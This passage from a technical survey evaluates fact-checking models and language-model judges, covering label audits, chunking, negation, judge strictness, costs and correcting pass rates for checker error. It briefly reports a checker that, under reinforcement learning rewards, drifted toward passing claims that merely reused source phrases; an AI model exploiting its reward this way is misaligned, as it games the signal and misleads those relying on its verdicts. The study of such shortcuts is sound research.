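*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested for a different shortcut with a set of sentence pairs called HANS. In many of these pairs, the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it. For example, "The nurse was thanked by the pilot" does not entail "The nurse thanked the pilot". Models that did well on ordinary test data labelled most such pairs as entailed. They had apparently learned that a hypothesis made of the premise's words usually follows from it, as it did in their training data.

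These results date from 2018 and 2019, and training data has changed since. For example, MiniCheck's paired documents keep a model from learning to predict the label from the claim alone. The shortcut that HANS exposed has been harder to remove.

Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026), in *ThinknCheck*, trained a 1-billion-parameter checker to write a short explanation before each verdict. Training on worked explanations gave a balanced accuracy of 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact. Accuracy fell to 74.2% when they added reinforcement learning with rewards for the right verdict and the right output format. They read the outputs and found that the model had drifted toward passing claims that reused the source's phrases.

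### Evidence in distant passages

Evidence scattered across an article also causes false fails, as in the earlier example of the company founder's arrest, where no single chunk supports the claim.

Godbole and Jia measured how much this matters in practice. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B can read long documents whole, so they ran it that way and then again with each source cut into 500-word chunks. In the second run, a claim passed if any chunk supported it. The table covers only claims with sources longer than 500 words, and the average is over the 12 datasets that have them:

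| | α, whole source | α, chunks | β, whole source | β, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 36% | 31% | 14% | 21% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 76% | 62% | 8% | 17% |
| WiCE | 14% | 9% | 16% | 37% |
| ClaimVerify | 41% | 41% | 10% | 10% |

Splitting up the source made the checker reject more good claims on all 12 datasets. The effect was largest on WiCE, where β more than doubled. ClaimVerify has even longer sources than WiCE, but its error rates barely changed, perhaps because a sentence from a search engine usually draws on a single passage. How widely the evidence is spread through a document seems to matter more than the document's length.

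To test that explanation, Godbole and Jia looked for claims that shared more wording with the whole source than with any single chunk. On eight of 11 datasets, chunking changed more than 10% of the verdicts on these claims from pass to fail. It changed fewer than 5% from fail to pass on every dataset.

Chunking lowered α on 11 of the 12 datasets and left it unchanged on the other. This is more surprising, because the earlier arithmetic implied that α would rise. That arithmetic was based on the assumption that the model is as likely to err on a chunk as on a whole document. Here it evidently erred much less often on a chunk, perhaps because a long document contains more loosely related material that makes a bad claim look familiar.

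Chunking can help a model that can't process the whole source. The entailment model that Faujdar and Kadvani tested received only the first 800 characters of each article, and half of the articles were longer than about 3,450. Its area under the ROC curve for summaries was 56.7%, close to guessing. This rose to 62.9% with 1,600 characters but fell to 57.7% with 3,200, because the input exceeded the model's configured limit. Splitting the article into chunks and the summary into sentences gave 68.3% but took about twenty times as much computation.

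### Negation and harmless rewording

If the source reads "The museum will stay open during the repairs", a summary can accurately say that the museum will not close. Some checkers give that summary a lower score just because it adds the word "not".

Ramprasad and Wallace tested this on summaries that contained errors. Human editors had already corrected each summary with as few changes as possible. Ramprasad and Wallace also had a GPT-4 model rewrite the summaries in ways that should not affect their accuracy, such as by simplifying sentences, replacing words with synonyms, changing the order or introducing a negation. A good checker's score should rise after the correction and stay about the same after the rewriting.

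Rewording a text with negation often lowered its scores from MiniCheck and UniEval, another trained checker, even when the meaning stayed the same. SummaC, AlignScore and UniEval were too sensitive to harmless edits in general. For some checkers, superficial rewriting changed the score more than correcting the error did. A difference between two generators' average scores might therefore reflect their writing styles rather than their accuracy.

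The experiment has two weaknesses. Ramprasad and Wallace checked only some of the rewritten summaries by hand, and a model told to add a negation may sometimes change the meaning. They also measured changes in scores rather than verdicts. A score that falls from 0.95 to 0.80 still passes at a threshold of 0.5, so the effect on β is unknown.

### Reasoning steps and specialist texts

Some claims require a calculation. If a source says that a baker made 12 trays of 8 rolls and sold 70, it supports the claim that 26 rolls were left without stating that number. Rao and colleagues built a test of 2,634 such claims from school mathematics problems, with one correct claim and one plausible but wrong claim for each problem.

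Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was right on 51.3% of these claims, and Rao and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter checker was right on 52.2%. Guessing would do about as well. Arithmetic mistakes made up 43% of their checker's errors.

Claims from scientific papers were also difficult. On SciFact, a dataset of such claims, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had a balanced accuracy of 50.0%, no better than guessing, and the new checker scored 64.7%. Excessive caution caused 41% of the new checker's errors on this dataset, and trouble with negation or time caused another 33%.

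A version of the new checker that gave verdicts without explanations scored 21.7% on SciFact. That is strangely low, because reversing every verdict would give 78.3%. The score may reflect a problem with the answer format, so it is poor evidence that writing explanations improves a checker's ability to check scientific claims.

Training the checker on 614 more examples from SciFact and 398 more from the mathematics test improved its accuracy somewhat, to 66.4% on scientific claims and 61.0% on arithmetic.

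These figures are all for English. The original MiniCheck models were trained only on English data, and in 2024 Tang, Laban and Durrett knew of no human-labelled dataset of language-model errors in another language to test them on. Good scores on English news are weak evidence about a checker's error rates on, say, German contracts.

### Checkers in late 2026

Average scores on LLM-AggreFact have risen slowly. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, released in 2024, scores 77.4%. Hobbs and Hinson list the six best published averages as of 15 November 2026, which range from 77.8% to 79.5%. Most of these top models are "decision models", which answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text. Those with a published size have 9 billion or 27 billion parameters, more than the small checkers discussed here.

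The 1-billion-parameter checker scored 78.1%, which would put it among the six, and the version with extra science and mathematics training scored 79.2%. But Rao and colleagues trained the checker on 24,100 examples from the benchmark's own validation portion. For several datasets, the validation and test portions are random halves of one collection, so the checker was trained on the same kinds of text, labelled in the same way, as those in the test. Its results on science and arithmetic are probably a better guide to its accuracy on unfamiliar material.

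Checkers have barely improved on the datasets where they do poorly. On ExpertQA, the six leading checkers score between 59.0% and 60.6%, and the main MiniCheck model scored 59.0% in 2024. On AggreFact-CNN, the leaders score between 63.9% and 67.8%, below the 69.9% of the older MiniCheck model, which has only 770 million parameters. The AggreFact-CNN results show no sign of progress, although a difference of a few points means little with 57 bad summaries in the test set.

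The two commercial decision models that Hobbs and Hinson used as components show the same pattern of false passes as Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. They passed 63% and 67% of the bad summaries of news, 53% and 57% of the bad claims about interviews, and 16% and 11% of the bad claims in FactCheck-GPT. All three checkers make this error most often on the same datasets, so the difficulty seems to lie largely in the texts.

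Hobbs and Hinson's combined system, which asks several models about each part of a claim separately, caught 33 of the 57 faulty news summaries, compared with 21 for the better of its two components. The errors that only the combined system found were typically two sides swapped, a wrong time or quantity, or a writer the article never names. AI agents that reviewed these cases attributed about half of the gains to reading a summary one sentence at a time. The added strictness also led the system to reject 29% of the good claims on WiCE, compared with 12% for the same component alone. Many of the rejected claims were fair paraphrases or lacked only a trivial detail.

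## How do small checkers compare with language models used as judges?

In 2024, a small checker nearly matched GPT-4, the best judge at the time. The main model in *MiniCheck*, which has 770 million parameters, averaged 74.7% balanced accuracy on the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the benchmark's 13,000 test claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 (about 18 minutes on a rented graphics processor) with the small model. Claude 3 Opus cost more than GPT-4, at $165, but scored lower, at 74.1%.

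The two models had similar averages but differed widely on individual datasets. GPT-4 led by 8 points on the Wikipedia sentences in WiCE, while the small model led by 7 points on the search engines' answers in ClaimVerify. The comparison also assumed that the human labels were right and that a prompt without worked examples gave GPT-4 a fair chance, but both assumptions turned out to be doubtful.

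### An audit of the labels

Seo and colleagues examined the labels in June 2025. They took 1,749 claims from 14 datasets: the 11 in LLM-AggreFact, plus SciFact, HoVer and CoverBench. About half of the claims had the label "supported", and a language model had already removed claims that were too vague to check. The search for bad labels had three steps:

1. Four large language models judged every claim and explained their verdicts.
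2. Where a verdict contradicted the human label, another model checked whether the explanation was complete, coherent and sound. This left 344 claims.
3. Two of the researchers read each of the 344 and decided who was right.

The original label was clearly right for only 68 of them. It was wrong for 117 (6.7% of the whole collection), and the other 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. In one ambiguous case, a football report refers to "United" and the claim to the "Red Devils", a nickname of Manchester United. The report supports the claim only if the checker may use that knowledge.

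Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous claims and called the result ClearFacts. The table gives the F1 averaged over the two labels for the five best checkers in their ranking. The judges here had no worked examples:

| Checker | Original labels | ClearFacts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 |
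| Qwen 32B, trained to reason | 70.8 | 82.9 |
| Llama 70B, trained to reason | 69.7 | 81.7 |

The small checker fell from second place to fifth. All the scores rose, but the judges' scores rose more.

The design of the audit may explain part of that fall. A label came up for review only if at least one of four large language models disagreed with it. If all four shared a human annotator's mistake, the wrong label stayed, even if the small checker was right. Seo and colleagues kept the four models out of the ranking, but other large models probably make many of the same judgments. The corrections themselves look sound, because two people confirmed each one.

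Seo and colleagues also warn against applying their total of about 16% to the full datasets, because they had filtered and balanced the sample. Still, the audit casts doubt on one of the worst results for small checkers, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's false pass rate of 69.5% on AggreFact-CNN. At least 15 of the 47 sampled summaries labeled "unsupported" in that dataset were actually supported, so the rate probably includes some summaries that the checker was right to pass.

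### Worked examples and multi-step claims

Seo and colleagues then gave each judge nine worked examples, three for each of the labels "supported", "not supported" and "contradictory". Eleven of the twelve judges improved. The best, OpenAI's o1, rose from 85.4 to 88.7, and GPT-4o rose from 83.3 to 87.3. GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of examples, so the choice of examples made little difference to its score.

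That put o1 7.5 points ahead of Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. The lead varied greatly with the origin of the claims:

| Origin of the claims | o1 with examples | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 93.2 | 89.8 | 3.4 |
| LLM-AggreFact | 90.9 | 86.7 | 4.2 |
| HoVer (several steps of reasoning) | 87.9 | 76.8 | 11.1 |
| CoverBench (tables and other complex sources) | 78.5 | 60.0 | 18.5 |

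HoVer and CoverBench supply about a third of the claims but account for roughly 60% of the much larger model's overall lead over the small checker. The small checker was therefore fairly close on ordinary summaries and answers.

Training can close some of the remaining gap. ClearCheck, the 8-billion-parameter checker that Seo and colleagues trained partly on multi-step claims, scored 83.8 overall. The general-purpose Llama model they built it from scored 67.2 without examples in its prompt and 73.9 with them. For a model of that size, training raised the score much more than adding examples did.

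### With and without the source

Judges have since improved at many tasks, but their lead on LLM-AggreFact has not clearly grown. In October 2026, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, at the company Hosho, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,100 claims from the benchmark, 100 from each dataset. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports their balanced accuracies as between 77.5% and 79.5%. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, from 2024, scores 77.4% on the full test set.

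Small checkers and language model judges also have similar error rates. Kumar and colleagues report that a judge shown the document wrongly failed 15% of supported claims. The range of balanced accuracies implies that it wrongly passed between 26% and 30% of unsupported claims. In Godbole and Jia's test, the small checker wrongly failed an average of 16% of supported claims and wrongly passed an average of 31% of unsupported ones.

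This comparison is rough because it uses only 100 claims per dataset. The benchmark may also be unable to measure much more progress, because a judge that gets better at the task eventually loses points mainly where the labels are wrong. On the LLM-AggreFact claims in ClearFacts, o1 with examples scored 84.6 before the audit and 90.9 after it.

Kumar and colleagues mainly wanted to know how much a judge depends on seeing the source. They ran each judge twice with the same prompt, once with the document and once without:

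| | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, range over three judges | 56.5% to 58.7% | 77.5% to 79.5% |

The most expensive judge costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest. Without the document, all three scored more than 18 points below the worst judge that had it.

One of their examples shows why. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give enough information to determine the cost. Without the passages, a judge found nothing wrong with this reply in any of three runs. When given the passages, the judge pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. The reply is fluent and cautious, so the error can't be detected from the reply alone.

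This result is obvious, but it matters because many general-purpose judging prompts leave out the source. They include only the user's request and the answer, sometimes with a model answer for comparison. A small entailment model can't run without a source text as its premise, which keeps its users from omitting it.

More material is not always better, either. Kumar and colleagues tested several additions and substitutions:

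- **Another article's text.** When a judge received a source of the right length that belonged to a different answer, it made 20.9 false complaints per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no source and 7.5 with the right one.
- **A model summary.** On FRANK, a dataset of news summaries, the article raised a judge's balanced accuracy from 56.5% to 76.9%. Adding a correct human-written summary beside the article cut it to 61.8%. The judge apparently treated facts missing from the human summary as errors, although the article supported them.
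- **A model answer to a question with one right answer.** Here the addition helped, and the model answer alone gave 91.9%, compared with 85.2% for the source. Most of the difficulty disappears when a good answer has to match the model one.
- **A few relevant sentences.** The three source sentences nearest to each claim made up 11% of the source. With only these, the judge found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% with the whole source, though it made slightly more false complaints.

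The last result suggests a way to reduce the cost of using an expensive judge. But it comes from question answering, where the evidence is usually in one place. Three sentences per claim may not be enough for summaries that combine distant passages.

### An entailment graph against a judge

Kumar and colleagues also built a checker without a generative model. It uses DeBERTa-v3-large, a small entailment model of the kind described earlier, but combines the results differently.

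Plain pairwise scoring keeps only the highest score for each claim, as SummaC does, and a claim with one wrong detail can score almost as high as a correct one. The median entailment score was 0.986 for claims containing an error and 0.995 for claims without one. With this scoring, the model found 64% of the errors that human annotators had marked in RAGTruth.

The *entailment graph* keeps more of the information. Its nodes are the requirements of the task, the sentences of the source and the claims in the answer. Its links record whether one node supports, conflicts with or covers another, and how specific it is. The program then searches for patterns of links that indicate an error. For instance, a claim strongly supported by one sentence could still count as an error because it conflicts with another. Each report lists the sentences and probabilities behind it, so a reader can check it.

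The comparison covers 390 answers from RAGTruth, with the source available to both checkers:

| | Marked errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 92.7% | 5.6 |
| Judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 91.5% | 7.5 |

The graph detected slightly more of the errors and produced a quarter fewer false alarms, so a small entailment model can do better when the surrounding program uses more than the model's highest score.

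The comparison doesn't show that either checker is ready to filter answers. Both made several false complaints per error-free answer on average, so rejecting every answer that drew a complaint would probably discard most good ones. Kumar and colleagues also ran the judge three times on each answer and kept every complaint, which inflates both the number of errors it found and the number of false complaints. A single run might have made fewer false complaints than the graph, but it would also have found fewer errors.

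The graph did poorly on summaries. Given 200 pairs of good and bad summaries, it flagged 96% of the bad ones but also 92% of the good ones, a balanced accuracy of 52.2%. On LLM-AggreFact it scored 62.1%, well below the 75.0% that Kumar and colleagues cite for the 770-million-parameter MiniCheck model. They attribute this to paraphrase, because the entailment model treats a reworded claim as unsupported. The entailment model was not trained on summaries, while MiniCheck's training data includes paraphrased claims.

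The judge also struggled with long documents. On summaries from the same benchmark, HaluEval, seeing the source raised its balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%, apparently because it could not find or use the evidence in the source.

### Lenient judges and strict judges

Judges can be far too lenient or far too strict. The most lenient ones appear in AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a study from the National University of Singapore. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. On average they accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

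Language models that reviewed whole programs made the opposite error. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. The models had to judge whether each program met its description, but could not run the code. Many rejected large numbers of correct programs.

Converted to the two rates used here, the results look like this:

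| Judge and task | False pass rate (α) | False fail rate (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 models, programming feedback | over 75% | under 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, programming feedback | 46.5% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o, program review, yes or no only | 2.4% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o, program review, with an explanation | 0% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o, program review, with an explanation and a fix | 0% | 73.2% |

The last three rows are for HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks that Jin and Chen used. They cover the same programs and differ only in the prompt. Asking for an explanation and a correction made GPT-4o reject nearly three-quarters of the correct programs, and its balanced accuracy fell from 86% to 63%. On another set, MBPP, its false fail rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

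The likely reason is that a request for a fix implies that something needs fixing. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs, and the results support this. In about 48% of them, the model alleged a fault in the logic, often without an example that would expose it, and in 14% it cited a requirement that was not in the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

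Some models reacted less strongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's false fail rate on HumanEval rose from 26.2% with the simplest prompt to 36.0% with the longest. Asking Mistral Small for an explanation lowered its false fail rate from 35.9% to 31.1% but raised its false pass rate from 6.7% to 14.6%. A prompt tuned on one judge can therefore have the opposite effect on another.

Some of the rejections may also not be mistakes, because a short description can be read in several ways and the "correct" program follows only one of them. Counting these rejections as errors could inflate β, but it can't explain why a longer prompt raised β so much.

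Much of the contrast between the two studies comes from the kinds of bad text they used. The faulty programs mostly contained deliberate bugs, many of them visible in a single line. The invalid feedback came from language models' failed attempts to give valid feedback, so it was plausible, and a judge had to understand the student's program to refute it. The prompts also differed, since program reviewers are expected to find faults. Judges of formatting and style rules showed the same split between accidental and deliberate violations.

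*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that smaller models were mildly lenient judges. It tested 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on judging answers to mathematics, science and general reasoning questions, with the correct answer in the prompt. The best, Phi-4, agreed with a program's verdict on 89.6% of 64,824 answers. For the three best judges, 60% to 65% of errors were wrong answers that they accepted.

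This understates the difference between the two error rates if wrong answers were the minority. For example, if a fifth of the answers were wrong, an overall error rate of 10.4%, with false passes making up 62% of the errors, would mean an α of about 32% and a β of about 5%.

But some of those errors may come from the program that supplied the labels. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, nine combinations of judge and prompt scored between 79.2% and 79.8%. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to have almost exactly the same error rate, about one question in five, when they are given the answer. It seems more likely that the program misread many of the answers it labeled.

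An instruction can also make a judge more lenient or strict, though it has little effect on strong judges. When Laddha and colleagues told the judges to forgive minor errors, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% because it began to accept wrong answers that had plausible reasoning. Across six such instructions, Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points when it gave one-word verdicts. Phi-4-mini's accuracy was also stable with one-word verdicts, but when it reasoned at length, an instruction to be strict cut its accuracy from 87.6% to 75.7%.

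Several lenient judges together can be stricter than one. AICET used the 14 judges to estimate what share of each model's feedback was valid. With single judges, the worst estimate was off by 17.6 points. A majority vote reduced this only to 14.8, because most judges accepted the same bad feedback. When feedback was rejected if at least four judges rejected it, the largest error fell to 2.8 points. This rule suits judges that rarely reject anything, but it would make program reviewers like those of Jin and Chen reject even more correct programs.

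### What the judge already knows

What a large model learned in training can interfere with a check that should depend only on the source. A judge may pass a claim that is true but absent from the source, or fail a claim that repeats the source but contradicts what the model learned. In the earlier example of a misprinted age, a judge that had learned the correct age might fail a summary that copied the article.

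Kumar and colleagues found signs of the second error on HaluEval's questions. A judge given only an answer wrongly flagged 20% of the correct ones. The figure was 54% when the judge was also given the question, and 15% when it was given the supporting text as well. They attribute the 54% to the judge forming its own answer to the question and using that as the standard. This is plausible, but the first two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not be the only cause.

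The ambiguous claims that Seo and colleagues removed from ClearFacts bear on the first error. About a fifth of them depended on knowledge that the source did not state, like the football club's nickname. The table gives the share of these claims that each checker passed:

| Checker | No examples | Nine examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 65.6% |
| o1 | 84.4% | 53.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56.2% | 37.5% |
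| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 59.4% | |

None of these figures is better than another, because the right verdict is open to dispute. The examples evidently made judges less likely to fill gaps in the source from memory, so a developer who wants a strict reading can ask for one by including examples of true claims that the source doesn't support.

There were only about 32 such claims, so small differences between checkers mean little. The set also contains only claims on which at least one large model disagreed with the human label. That selection alone would produce low scores for large models, and it probably explains why o1's F1 on all 159 ambiguous claims was just 9.4. Seo and colleagues suggest that the datasets follow different conventions for ambiguous cases, which may also be true.

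A developer can test whether a judge relies on memory by changing a well-known fact in both the source and the claim. If the source now says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the judge should accept a claim that it is in Rome and reject a claim that it is in Paris. Small checkers need the same test because they also start as general language models and retain some of what they learned in training.

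### Repeated runs and price

A small checker that returns a score gives essentially the same score every time for the same two texts. A judge's verdict may change between runs, because the model usually picks each word of its answer at random from the likely ones. In the test of format and style rules described earlier, some judges changed their verdict on up to a third of the constraints over five runs.

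A judge's average accuracy can stay stable while its verdicts on individual texts change, because new errors can replace old ones. Kumar and colleagues repeated one of their FRANK tests with new samples from the same judge and got balanced accuracies of 55.2%, 55.5% and 55.1%. That is stable enough to compare two generators on hundreds of texts, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular text would get the same verdict again.

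Replacing one judge with another changes more verdicts. In the ClearFacts study, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict on 85.3% of the clear claims and 69.2% of the ambiguous ones. A company that hosts a judge may also update the model without notice, as Laddha and colleagues point out, so error rates measured one month may not hold the next. A judge sometimes returns no usable verdict. About 9.7% of the judges' outputs in the AICET study were missing or malformed, although the best judges in *SLMJURY* gave readable verdicts more than 99.8% of the time.

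The price of a judge depends as much on how much it writes as on which model it is. Suppose that each check sends 1,000 tokens to the model. At the list prices that Kumar and colleagues give, 13,000 checks would cost:

| | Verdict of 10 tokens | Reasoning of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $4 | $36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $68 | $390 |

At $0.24, the MiniCheck model still costs far less than the cheapest of these, though it now saves only a few dollars over a cheap judge that gives short verdicts. That saving hardly matters to a company that checks a few thousand texts a month, but it matters a great deal to one that checks every sentence of millions of answers or scores many attempts at each answer during training.

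Long reasoning is worth the extra computation only on some tasks. Laddha and colleagues tested 13 of their judges both with reasoning and with a one-word verdict. On mathematics, eight of the 13 were more accurate with a one-word verdict. On general reasoning, eight were more accurate when they reasoned first, and Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on a test of what pronouns refer to. But the judges were given the correct answer, so checking a mathematics solution mostly meant comparing two numbers. A judge without the answer has to do the calculation, and would probably be less accurate if it could give only a one-word verdict.

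### A small checker first, then a judge

Combining a small checker with a language model judge can save most of the cost of using the judge alone. At the 2024 prices in *MiniCheck*, running the small model on all 13,000 claims would have cost $0.24, and running GPT-4 on the least certain fifth would have cost about $21.40. Together, that is roughly a fifth of the cost of running GPT-4 on every claim.

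What this does to the error rates depends on which texts go to the judge. Take the earlier example of 1,000 summaries, of which 900 are good, and a small checker with an α of 30% and a β of 10%. Let the judge have an α of 20% and a β of 10%, and suppose that the two make their mistakes independently:

| Arrangement | Summaries the judge reads | Bad summaries passed (of 100) | Good summaries failed (of 900) |
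|---|---|---|---|
| Small checker alone | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Judge alone | 1,000 | 20 | 90 |
| Judge rereads what the checker failed | 160 | 44 | 9 |
| Judge rereads what the checker passed | 840 | 6 | 171 |

If the judge rereads only the summaries that the small checker fails, it has few to read, because a good generator produces few failures, and nearly all the good summaries end up passing. But more bad summaries get through than with the small checker alone, because the judge passes some that the checker caught. If the judge instead rereads the summaries that the checker passes, nearly all the bad ones are stopped, but the judge has to read almost as many summaries as it would without the checker, and almost twice as many good ones fail.

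One compromise is to send the judge only the texts that the small checker scores in an uncertain middle range. Some of these would have passed and others would have failed, so the judge can reduce both false passes and false failures, but the small checker's confident mistakes remain.

It is also too optimistic to assume that small checkers and judges make errors independently, because they tend to fail on the same datasets. If the judge passes the same bad summaries as the checker, having it reread what the checker passed will catch far fewer of them than the table suggests. A user can measure this by running both on a few hundred labelled texts and counting how many of the checker's errors the judge corrects and how many new ones it adds.

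The ClearFacts results suggest using a text's content as well as its score to decide whether to send it to the judge. The small checker was about 4 points behind o1 on ordinary claims but 18.5 behind on CoverBench's tables and other complex sources. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B also did no better than guessing on claims that required arithmetic, and its scores on such claims may not fall in the undecided band. A simple program could send every claim with a calculation or a table to the judge and leave most of the others to the small checker.

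## Can a measured pass rate be corrected for the checker's errors?

Developers also use checkers to measure how often a generator gets things right. They run the checker on a large sample and report the share that passes, as Vectara's ranking does. This share, the *pass rate* q, includes false passes and leaves out the good texts that the checker failed:

- q = π(1 − β) + (1 − π)α

In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 summaries are good, α is 30% and β is 10%, so q is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%. If only half of a generator's summaries are good, q is 60%. The measured pass rate is therefore too low for the better generator and too high for the worse one. The checker's two kinds of error cancel out only when π = α/(α + β), which is 75% here. The gap between the two generators also shrinks from 40 points to 24, because the checker's errors multiply every difference in π by 1 − α − β.

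### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard solution in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language model judges. Collecting the terms in π gives q = α + π(1 − α − β), so:

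- π = (q − α) / (1 − α − β)

For the first generator this is (0.84 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 90%. For the second it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, or 50%.

If the checker is better than chance, its true pass rate must lie between α and 1 − β. Correcting a measured rate outside that range gives an impossible result, such as 104% good text, which users normally cut to 100%. Vectara's checker rejected 6.5% of the best model's summaries in October 2026, so by the same limits, β on those summaries was probably no higher than about 6.5%. The rejection rate alone is not enough to estimate α. If the checker passed half of the bad summaries, the true share of bad ones could be anywhere from 0% (if β was 6.5%) to 13% (if β was zero).

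### When the correction is unstable

The formula divides by 1 − α − β, which magnifies any error in the pass rate q. With the rates Godbole and Jia measured for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a one-point error in q becomes an error in π of 1.3 points on REVEAL, 4 points on AggreFact-CNN and 5 points on ExpertQA. When α + β reaches 1, the checker passes good and bad texts equally often, so the pass rate does not depend on π.

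Users also have to estimate α and β from a calibration set. If they check n texts and have human labels for m₁ other good texts and m₀ bad ones, the approximate variance of the corrected estimate is:

- [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)²α(1 − α)/m₀ + π²β(1 − β)/m₁] / (1 − α − β)²

Suppose the calibration set for the better generator has 200 texts, 180 good and 20 bad. With 1,000 checked texts, the 95% interval around the estimate of 90% is about ±8.3 points. If α and β were known exactly, it would be ±3.8 points.

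Most of the extra width comes from β, because most of the texts are good. If the user assumes β is 10% when it is 15%, the correction gives 82.5% instead of 90%. If the user assumes α is 30% when it is 35%, it gives 90.8%. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then using the error rates estimated from it to decide how many good and bad texts to label.

A simpler way to use 200 human labels is to count how many of the texts are good. If the texts are a random sample of the generator's output, this gives an interval of ±4.2 points, half as wide as the corrected one. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better, assuming unlimited automatic verdicts. If α and β are equal, both must be below about 15% when half the texts are good, and below about 7% when 90% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the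 better of two answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

The correction is therefore most useful when someone can label a calibration set once and reuse it for many generators. Lee and colleagues show that this reuse works even if π changes, as long as α and β stay the same.

### Uncorrected estimates

Godbole and Jia compared the share of claims that each checker rejected with the share that human annotators marked as unsupported. They did this separately for each generator. The table shows one generator's results on TofuEval-MediaSum, the summaries of interviews:

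| | Unsupported claims | Summaries with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo as a judge | 6.3% | 19.2% |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa version | 31.4% | 78.8% |

Per claim, the judge's estimate was 12.9 points too low and the small checker's was 12.2 points too high. Per summary, the judge's was 29.8 points too low and the small checker's happened to be 29.8 points too high. The two have almost the same balanced accuracy on this dataset, 68.5% and 68.8%, but the judge rarely marks anything as failing and the small checker often does, so their pass rates are wrong in opposite directions.

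Such errors can make a benchmark look easier than it is. The best generator on these interviews got 18.6% of its claims wrong according to the human labels. The lowest error rate according to the judge was 6.3%, which would suggest that little room for improvement remained.

Checkers were somewhat more reliable for ranking generators. Godbole and Jia compared pairs of generators on eight datasets, each with six generators. They tested whether each pair differed significantly by the human labels, then repeated the test with each checker's verdicts. The two results disagreed for 26% of pairs when GPT-4-turbo was the checker and 20% when Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was. In those cases, the checker either missed a significant difference in the labels or reported one that the labels did not support. Neither checker rated a generator significantly better than another when the labels showed it was significantly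 worse.

### Three adjustments on RAGTruth

To see whether a few labels could repair the estimates, Godbole and Jia took the claims from one generator in RAGTruth as a calibration set. They used them to adjust Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, then estimated the error rates of the other five generators. They repeated this with each generator as the source of the calibration set. The table gives the average size of the error, in percentage points, for the four parts of the dataset:

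| Adjustment | CNN/Daily Mail | Recent news | MS MARCO | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 3.0 | 14.4 | 15.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 15.3 | 10.5 | 7.2 | 26.9 |
| Threshold with best balanced accuracy | 14.8 | 10.2 | 20.2 | 19.3 |
| Threshold at which errors cancel | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 6.0 |

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which Godbole and Jia call "adjusted counts", helped on one part of their data and made matters worse on the other three. Its worst results came from calibrating on generators that rarely made mistakes. On CNN/Daily Mail, annotators marked only 0.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims as unsupported, so the estimate of α was based on very few examples. Applying the checker error rates estimated on GPT-3.5-turbo to the other generators gave an average error of 65.6 points. Calibrating on Llama 2 13B, which had 9.6% unsupported claims, gave an average error of 1.8 points. Godbole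 and Jia advise against calibrating on the generator with the fewest errors.

Tuning for balanced accuracy made the estimates worse on all four parts. Balanced accuracy weights α and β equally, but β affects the pass rate much more when most claims are good. If 95% of claims are good, raising β by 10 points lowers the pass rate by 9.5 points, while raising α by 10 points increases it by only 0.5.

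The last row uses the threshold that gives as many false passes as false fails in the calibration set, so that the set's pass rate equals π. This was the only adjustment that helped on every part. The pass-rate equation may explain why. If the errors cancel for a generator with a share π of good text, and α and β stay the same for another generator with a share π′, the second generator's pass rate is too high by (α + β)(π − π′). If α + β is 40% and the second generator is ten points worse, the estimate is four points too high. This method shrinks the difference between generators by multiplying it by α + β, which is below 1, whereas Rogan–Gladen enlarges errors by dividing them by a number below 1.

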